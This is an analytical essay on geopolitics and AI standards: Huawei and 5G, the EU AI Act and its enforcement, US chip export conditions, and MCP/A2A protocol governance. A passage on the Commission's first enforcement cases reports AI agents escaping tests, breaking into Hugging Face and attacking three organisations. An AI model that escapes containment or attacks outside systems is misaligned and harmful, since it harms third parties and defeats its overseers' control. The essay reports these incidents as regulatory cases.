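In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which stops companies from supplying American technology to a listed firm without a licence. The order unintentionally affected standards work, because an engineer who explained a design to a working group with Huawei staff present might be exporting technology. American rules exempt published information, and 3GPP publishes its contributions, but company lawyers were less sure about informal conversations. Some American engineers spoke less or stayed away. The IEEE, an American engineering association that also writes standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days.

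Huawei's engineers continued to attend 3GPP, so the restriction on sharing technology with Huawei was weakening the American side in the discussions. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop a standard, and in 2022 it extended this permission to other listed companies. A government can withhold chips from a rival, but if it keeps its own engineers out of a standards committee, the other members write the standard without them.

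### Security rules stayed with governments

Equipment makers and patent owners never gained the same influence over security. European governments had some influence over it in the GSM years. They restricted exports of the standard's stronger cipher, A5/1, and manufacturers supplied many countries outside Europe with a deliberately weaker one, A5/2. Buyers had few ways to object while European companies dominated equipment supply.

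In 5G each government decides for itself which options to require. Under 3GPP's working procedures, options required by one country's regulations "shall be included" in the specifications, and members should not debate whether to include them. China used this kind of flexibility when it wanted its own cipher, ZUC, for its 4G networks. 3GPP added ZUC alongside two other ciphers, and operators elsewhere can ignore it.

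The bans on Huawei's equipment were national decisions too. Australia excluded the company from its 5G networks in 2018 because it considered a supplier subject to a foreign government's orders too great a risk. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of each network. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools. British security officials could no longer vouch for the replacement chips, so in July Britain ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. By restricting supply, the United States changed another country's security rules, which its engineers in 3GPP had no means of doing.

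Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, although the chief executive of Ericsson, the country's leading telecom manufacturer, publicly opposed the decision. Ericsson then lost most of its share of new 5G contracts in China.

The bans shut Huawei out of some of the richest equipment markets but left its technology in the 5G standard. A 5G phone sold in London still uses polar codes to decode control messages, and its maker needs licences to Huawei's patents. In 2021 Huawei capped its royalty at $2.50 per 5G phone. It earned about $560 million from patent licences in 2022, less than 1 percent of its revenue, while Qualcomm's licensing business brought in more than $6 billion in that company's financial year. Governments could take away Huawei's equipment contracts, which were worth far more to it than the royalties.

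## The European Union's AI rules, written without a technological lead

No European company leads in AI, and the best known, France's Mistral AI, is well behind the leading American developers. The European Union nevertheless adopted the AI Act in 2024, which applies to any company that sells AI systems there. Any influence the Union has over AI rules elsewhere must come from something other than a technological lead, so its record helps show how much a lead adds.

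### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Companies and governments outside Europe often follow European rules without being forced to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the Union can spread its rules without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. In the de facto version, companies apply European rules worldwide because one version of a product is easier to make than two. In the de jure version, foreign governments copy the rules into their own laws.

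Bradford's *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview, lists five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet:

- It has a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the staff and powers to enforce rules.
- Its politicians are willing to write strict rules.
- The rules cover something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
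- Companies find it impractical to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, meets these conditions fairly well. Suppose an American company runs an app with millions of European users. It does not want to lose them and cannot move them to a country with weaker rules. National regulators can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. It could build a separate European version, but the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their products from the start ("privacy by design"), so using the European settings for everyone is often simpler.

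Many governments have also passed similar laws. ITIF, a think tank critical of European regulation, says in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that some of them did so to keep access to the European market. If so, the Union was imposing something like a supply condition, but offering access to customers instead of technology.

### Applying the conditions to AI models

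The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, took effect in August 2025. Developers have to document their models and adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks.

The Union has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers, and none of the leading American developers has stopped selling to them. Its rules are also strict by international standards. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), the United States had no federal law covering such models as of October 2025.

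Regulatory capacity is weaker. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even if both existing teams worked only on those models, their 72 people would be less than half the recommended number.

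The duties apply to any company that offers a model in the Union, even if the company is based elsewhere. But the Act exempts research, and most advanced research takes place outside Europe anyway.

Whether a company can offer a separate version of its product in Europe depends on what the rule requires. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and leaving out material that European copyright owners have withheld would cut profits outside Europe by $100 million. Training a second model only for Europe would cost ten times what it saved, so the developer would follow the European rule everywhere. But a developer can show only European users a notice that they are talking to a chatbot, and it can prepare documents for the AI Office without changing the product. The Union is therefore likely to have more influence over how developers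 train and test models than over the features that users see.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for these models are general, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign can show compliance by following the code, and the rest have to show it some other way. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

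*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach". Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was among the first signatories (TechInformed), and the Commission's list still has none.

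The signatures are weaker evidence of European influence than they seem. The safety chapter tells developers to set up a framework for identifying and reducing risks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published such frameworks before the code existed. The Union did change the frameworks' legal status. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, but it now has to justify its safety measures to a regulator.

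### Late standards and a later deadline

The Act's strictest rules for ordinary products cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details, and a company that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

These standards were late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted an exceptional measure that let a draft skip the final vote if it passed the public comment stage, with any remaining comments left for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Even so, the first standard, on quality management, did not appear until July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May 2026 the standard on risk management was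 still a draft out for comment. Companies and governments elsewhere therefore had no finished European specification to adopt, and the Union lost part of the advantage of legislating first.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was meant partly to give companies time to obtain the standards before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Parliament passed it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

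| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes nude images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |

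The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, although the Commission can add AI requirements under the separate machinery law, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. They reduced paperwork for smaller companies.

### American pressure

At a Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The Trump administration then put pressure on the EU over its digital rules in general. It threatened tariffs and export controls, and in December 2025 it banned a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. It also made looser digital rules a condition for lowering its 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered a "digital dialogue" but no change to European law, as Corlin and Tadeo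 (2026) report in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*.

Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, finds it hard to separate American influence on the omnibus from the Union's own priorities. But European motives seem to have been stronger. European leaders called for simpler regulation in October and November 2024, before Trump returned to office, and some 50 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, later asked for a pause in applying the Act. If the White House had dictated the changes, it would probably have started with the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. The amendments left those duties in place and delayed rules that affect many European manufacturers.

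American pressure has had a clearer effect on the timing of penalties. Velliet reports that the Commission delayed fines on Apple and Meta in April 2025, and one on Google that September, because of trade negotiations. It still imposed all three. In July 2026 it announced another fine on Google, of €890 million, under its competition rules for digital markets. Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation of its trade practices.

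### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

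Its first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the Union.

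Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The research exemption may decide the cases. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. The answer also affects the strength of the Brussels effect. If the Act covers internal tests, a developer will have to meet European standards for containing its models before it has decided where to sell them, which will also benefit people outside Europe. Otherwise, the Commission can regulate only the models that companies choose to offer in Europe.

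### Do the rules travel?

The best argument that developers apply the European rules worldwide is that training separate models for each market is expensive. The companies that signed the code sell largely the same models everywhere, so any safety testing they do for the AI Office also covers the models they sell in America. But signing the code does not prove that a company changed anything outside Europe, since the company could prepare the same paperwork and still treat customers elsewhere differently.

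Companies can also withhold products from Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, barred developers based in the EU from using the multimodal models. Apple postponed the European launch of its AI features in 2024 and brought them to European iPhones the next year. These decisions predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the companies were mainly objecting to other European laws. But they show that a developer can train a single model and still choose where to release it.

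Foreign governments have copied the AI Act less than they copied the GDPR. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, most resembles the AI Act, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was suspended in early 2025. Colorado adopted the first comprehensive American state law on private companies' use of AI, but by late 2025 a task force was working on changes to it.

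In 2021 Bradford expected other countries to accept that unregulated markets were dangerous, but the American federal government revoked its main AI order in January 2025. According to Velliet, Britain delayed its planned AI bill to stay in line with Washington. Britain, Japan and South Korea have signed technology agreements with the United States that commit them to "pro-innovation" AI policies. The government of the leading country in AI has therefore been able to limit the spread of European rules without proposing a detailed alternative.

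The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that any decline would be the fault of European lawmakers, whose overconfidence in their influence led them to write poor rules. That may explain the omnibus, since the Act set deadlines before its standards existed, but it explains Britain's decision less well, because American policy had also changed.

### What a leader needs from a large market

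A company with a modest lead still needs customers, and governments control access to them, much as they controlled the coasts that Marconi's stations needed. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, a quarter of it from the Union, and makes $3 billion a year in profit there. It should accept any European terms that cost it less than $3 billion a year. The largest fine, 3 percent of worldwide revenue, would be $1.2 billion, so the developer would do better to pay it every year than to leave.

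The Union's bargaining power also depends on how far the best American model is ahead of the next best one available. The larger the gap, the more European users would lose if the Union excluded the leading model, and the less reason its developer has to fear exclusion. A developer with a modest lead is therefore easier to regulate than a dominant one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would strengthen Europe's position if they stayed close to the best.

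A technological leader that wants to write its own rules benefits from Europe's consent mainly because the EU can impose different terms on the same products. The leader can get that consent most easily by helping to draft the detailed rules. Meta did not sign the EU's AI code of practice, but it must still comply with the AI Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

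## Conditions attached to exported AI chips and infrastructure

The United States bargains with access to the chips that train and run advanced AI models, as the European Union does with access to its customers. Since 2022 the US government has restricted who can buy the chips, and has sometimes relaxed the restrictions in return for promises about security, investment and dealings with China. China offers developing countries a cheaper package of equipment, models, training and advice.

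### Few sellers, long reach

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them and needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Most developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so a buyer that switches to another company's chips has to rewrite and test much of its code.

American export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington can set terms for a chip that a Taiwanese factory sends to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a licence. Chips keep working without further supplies, so American leverage over a buyer comes mainly from the buyer's need for more chips.

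### From refusal to bargaining

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. It wanted to deny Chinese companies the computing power they needed for frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2023 the United States also began restricting sales to the Gulf states, because it feared that chips would reach China through them.

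In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that had close ties to China. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the partnership rested largely on G42's promise to end its ties with Huawei. Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement covering cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

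In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS tried to apply this kind of bargain to the whole world with its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Everyone else, including the UAE, faced a national cap on chip imports, which a company could exceed if it accepted security commitments. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule offered access to the most advanced American models and large chip clusters to those who accepted the safety and security measures.

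BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. In the meantime, BIS enforced its licence requirement only for certain countries of concern and for companies with head offices or parent companies in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil could import the chips without accepting any terms.

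### What the Emirates accepted

During a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump agreed to let the UAE buy advanced chips for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop anyone from diverting the chips. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports a quota of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

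The first approval, in late 2025, was for 35,000 chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that one gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000, so the full campus would use five years of the quota. The need for further chips gives the United States continuing leverage over the UAE, even though it cannot switch off those it has delivered. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that American officials tied further access to "demonstrable security compliance" at a meeting in March 2026. The first chips arrived in May.

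In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into one of its most trusted groups of countries (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American companies can now import advanced chips without a licence, while other buyers in the country still need one. To keep their status, the two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for American military operations, as well as its chip security, as a reason for the change.

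The two governments check the terms in several ways:

- BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to detect smuggling.
- Approved companies must follow rules on physical security and cybersecurity, with regular audits and checks by third parties, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). G42's version builds on an American government cybersecurity standard.
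- G42 is testing a system that uses cryptography to track every job on its chips and shows American partners in real time who is using them.

The tracking system is the most ambitious of these, but it is voluntary. In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomes it as a "voluntary framework." G42 has proposed it as a model for other countries that buy American chips, so the first proposal for inspection rules came from a buyer. G42 had good reason to make it, because a buyer that can prove who uses its chips can expect faster deliveries.

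American influence on the UAE was considerable by the first section's test. G42 would hardly have given up Huawei or opened its records to foreign officials if it could have bought equally good chips elsewhere.

### Second-best chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Federal Register (2026) published the detailed terms on 15 January. BIS would now consider each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse.

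Most of the conditions apply to the exporter. It must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and it can ship no more than half as many chips to China as it ships to American customers. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

The Chinese buyer must secure its building, screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips over the internet. The application must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places. No laboratory can confirm these promises once the chips are in China, so BIS has to rely much more on what companies tell it. The conditions let the buyer train any model, apart from the existing bans on certain users and military purposes.

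### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) released a rule against this on 15 November 2026, effective four days later. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The January rule allows exports to China of chips rated at up to 21,000 units.

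If a data centre rents a Chinese company 700 chips rated at 20,000 units each, the total is 14 million units, so the data centre's suppliers need a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites would not avoid this, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one. The rule also applies if the operator finds Chinese customers only after the chips arrive. Operators that already exceed the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would cover future chips because the United States can do little about chips already installed. Morrison Foerster's guide calls some of the rule's claims about past deals contestable, and companies can comment until 19 January.

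The same rule introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. American companies operating there are largely exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia may not need. The rule protects a security interest, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage.

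### The American package

The Trump administration also wants to increase AI exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American AI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages containing chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Proposals cannot include Chinese companies or technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, selected groups may get help from American diplomats, faster export licensing and referrals to government lenders.

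The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications by July, but the Secretary of Commerce had not yet chosen the winners. The rule excluding Chinese parts applies to sellers, but it also limits what buyers get in the package. One stated purpose of the order is to spread American standards and governance models along with the technology. However, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy" for other countries at a summit in New Delhi in February. In the same speech, he rejected global governance of AI.

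### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate friendly countries' supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The UAE joined in January 2026, and India joined on 20 February, during the New Delhi AI summit (Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026)). The EU signed in June. By then the group had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

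In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Lithuanian government has published in full, members say they want to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology and build trusted networks. They accept no inspections, deadlines or penalties. They are not guaranteed chips either. Members promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access" to the latest technology.

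A second text, a joint statement that 35 governments signed in June 2026, came closer to AI regulation by supporting "pro-innovation regulation". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules, but the wording is weaker. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "support", "aim" and "explore", and they name no law that anyone should repeal. According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg said Pax Silica would shape an American alternative to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement. He argued that the compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

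Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting critical technology. They proposed five working groups but left the implementation open. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved, or officials had spent, of a planned $250 million American fund.

Singapore was one of the ten, but on the same day BIS released its rule requiring licences for chips going there. Membership therefore does not guarantee access to chips, which gives other countries less reason to make concessions to join. The projects also face public opposition in some member countries. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

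### China's package

Chinese companies sell telecom networks, data centres and surveillance systems abroad, often with training and official advice. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, estimate the investments and contracts at more than $22 billion in 106 countries since 2017. They argue that these exports also spread Chinese approaches to governance. A ministry with Huawei machines in its data centre and Chinese consultants in its offices may find it easiest to copy Chinese rules, and Chinese models would already comply with them.

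China's rules require developers to check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent, or 200 items, contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes political material the Communist Party dislikes. If other countries adopted similar rules, an American developer would have to build a special version of its model, censor the existing one or leave the market.

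There is little evidence that this is happening. The $22 billion averages about $208 million per country over roughly nine years, and much of it paid for telecom networks and cameras, not AI. Wong and Fedasiuk cite plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and work to translate Chinese standards for Southeast Asian governments. They do not name a country that adopted China's training-data rules after buying Chinese equipment. They write that countries "may" copy the rules out of convenience, and concede that Chinese diplomacy may so far have been more performance than substance.

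Research on buyers gives further reason for doubt. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) found that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with each power only on selected issues and mediate between the rival systems. All three have joined Pax Silica, yet South Korea's AI law resembles the European one more than it resembles US policy. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same week that it got the United States and China to endorse the declaration from its own summit.

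These three countries have unusually strong technology industries, so they can bargain with both sides. Laos and Cambodia have fewer choices, and Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is more plausible there. Brookings reports that most countries cannot realistically build every layer of AI themselves. But depending on foreign chips does not oblige a government to copy the supplier country's laws, and so far few governments seem to have done so.

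### Whether to sell

Helberg said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he wants American-led systems to become "the global default". On this view, every country that builds on American chips and models strengthens the American position, and every refusal helps China. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly argued against Biden's export rules, saying that denying chips to allies would make those countries turn to China, according to The National (2026). Both companies had sales at stake, but the history of Ariane, the European rocket, gives their argument some support.

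Supporters of tighter controls reply that rivals' greatest shortage is computing power. Chinese developers who get American chips can train better models and sell them in competition with American ones. The same developers can also use chips in a third country over the internet, which is why BIS wrote its November rule.

The two sides often mean different things by "American standards." Selling chips widely spreads CUDA, and customers who have written their software for it will find it expensive to switch. But CUDA is a technical default, and using it does not commit anyone to American views on safety, privacy or military use. Whether widespread sales also spread those views depends on what the seller asks for in return.

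An exporter can secure terms only if it restricts sales but remains willing to sell. Buyers have no reason to promise anything if they can get chips freely, and they will look for substitutes if they expect a refusal. The United States secured the Emirati terms after it had held back licences since 2023 and then became willing to sell. Malaysia and Brazil could buy freely during the 18 months when BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule, and American officials got little from them in return.

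The case for selling chips with conditions attached is stronger for the UAE than for China. The UAE has no chip industry that could soon replace Nvidia, and the main danger is that Chinese users get access to the chips, a risk that audits and tracking can reduce. China has its own chip makers and a government determined to support them. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, an earlier and weaker Nvidia chip. China is therefore unlikely to let itself become dependent on Nvidia, but it can still use the chips it buys to catch up.

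### Security terms, but few others

| Arrangement | Governance terms | Commercial terms | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE chip agreement | Prevent diversion, secure the sites, align security rules | Matching investment in American data centres | Audits, a US officer, G42's tracking |
| H200 sales to China | Screen customers and remote users | A share of revenue for the US government, a cap on volume | Licence review, laboratory tests of the chips |
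| Remote-access rule | Get a licence to serve large Chinese customers | Easier terms for American companies | Suppliers' own checks, threat to future orders |
| Pax Silica | Shared aims, no binding duties | Cooperation on investment and exports | None |

The governance terms that buyers have accepted almost all concern who may have and use the chips. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 covers responsible AI, but the UAE Embassy's account gives no details of what it requires. None of the later arrangements requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or limit the size of a training run. The American government has not asked for such terms, so their absence is little evidence of whether it could get them. G42's tracking system records the work done on each chip, so it could help to enforce a limit on training, but the two governments would first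 have to agree on the limit.

The joint statement of June 2026 comes closest to an American rule on how other countries should regulate AI, but its effects are hard to see. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signing of the wider declaration as a step towards secure supply chains. Just over five weeks later, the Commission gained the power to fine American developers under the AI Act.

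Future conditions may apply to models as well as chips. The diffusion rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but BIS deleted that category in November 2026. In June, however, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw access at any time, so the United States could enforce conditions on the use of such models more easily than conditions on chips already shipped.

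## Agent protocols, open-weight models and formal AI standards

American conditions on chip sales bind only buyers who need a licence. A technical default can spread further because people can adopt it without signing anything. Developers are now settling on defaults for connecting AI agents to other software, and many build on free, downloadable models. Formal standards bodies are also writing rules for AI, but more slowly.

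### What an agent protocol does

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company database. If 10 AI applications each had to work with the same 100 tools, and every pair needed its own code, developers would write 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, they would add support for the protocol once to each application and each tool, or 110 times in total.

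Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. A tool's maker runs a program called a server, which lists the tool's functions and describes each in words. The AI application passes the list to the model. When the model selects a function and fills in the details, the application sends the request to the server and gives the model the result.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another, in April 2025. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. An agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address, listing its skills and the ways a caller can prove its identity. A second agent reads the card, logs in and sends a message. The first agent either answers at once or opens a task, which it can pause to ask for more information or credentials. The caller sees what the other agent returns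 but not its reasoning, memory or tools, so two companies can let their agents cooperate without revealing how those agents work.

### Rivals adopt MCP

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported MCP by December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), although their makers compete with Anthropic. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to tools through MCP reached 98 times their January level in August 2026. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November, up from just over 90 million in the same month a year earlier.

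Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same package every time they build a program. Use of the servers is also very uneven. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers but has install counts for only 24,806, and ten of those account for about 65 percent of measured installs. Use of the protocol by Anthropic's main competitors is better evidence that it has become the default.

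Anthropic's head start was short, and its rivals could easily have written something similar. But they lost little by adopting MCP, which is free and works with any company's model. A business that connects its database to Claude through MCP has also done most of the work of connecting it to ChatGPT. This made MCP easy to accept, but Anthropic gains much less from having MCP as the default than it would from a default that only its own products could use.

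A2A has wide support but is probably used less widely. More than 150 organisations backed it by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. But backing a protocol takes almost no effort, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users.

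### What Anthropic and Google kept

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. In *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026), Google vice president Rao Surapaneni said that customers were using agents from several suppliers and that these agents all had to work together. A cloud company can sell computing to these customers regardless of who made their agents, so Google had a commercial reason to give the protocol away.

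The foundation had 305 members by October, including China's Ant Group, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The Stack reports that eight companies each paid $350,000 for top-tier membership, which gives them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. The fee does not buy control of MCP's design. When Anthropic donated MCP, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025) announced that the protocol's maintainers would keep making the technical decisions and that the Linux Foundation would not dictate them.

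The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra, who helped create it at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works there, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026). Under MCP's governance rules, they can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other six Core Maintainers, who include engineers from Amazon and OpenAI. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules. Two-thirds of the eight must approve a change, so the pair need the support of at least four others. Lead Maintainers serve for life and choose their own successors, according to MCP's description of each role.

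This is more control than COMSAT had over Intelsat, because COMSAT could not remove members who voted against it. Intelsat's members had also promised to renegotiate, whereas MCP's rules set no date for doing so. But the seats belong to individuals, not their employers, so a Lead Maintainer who left Anthropic for a competitor would keep the post.

MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and publish a different version, so Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, goes too far in concluding that whoever owns the protocol owns a layer every rival's agent has to use. A rival version would have few users at first, as a rival internet root would. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could together move a large share of MCP's users if they agreed to, so the Lead Maintainers can probably use their veto only on matters the other companies care little about.

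According to Microsoft (2026), A2A's technical steering committee has representatives from several companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Google. Google therefore gave up more formal control over A2A than Anthropic did over its own protocol, but fewer people use A2A.

### The American standards initiative

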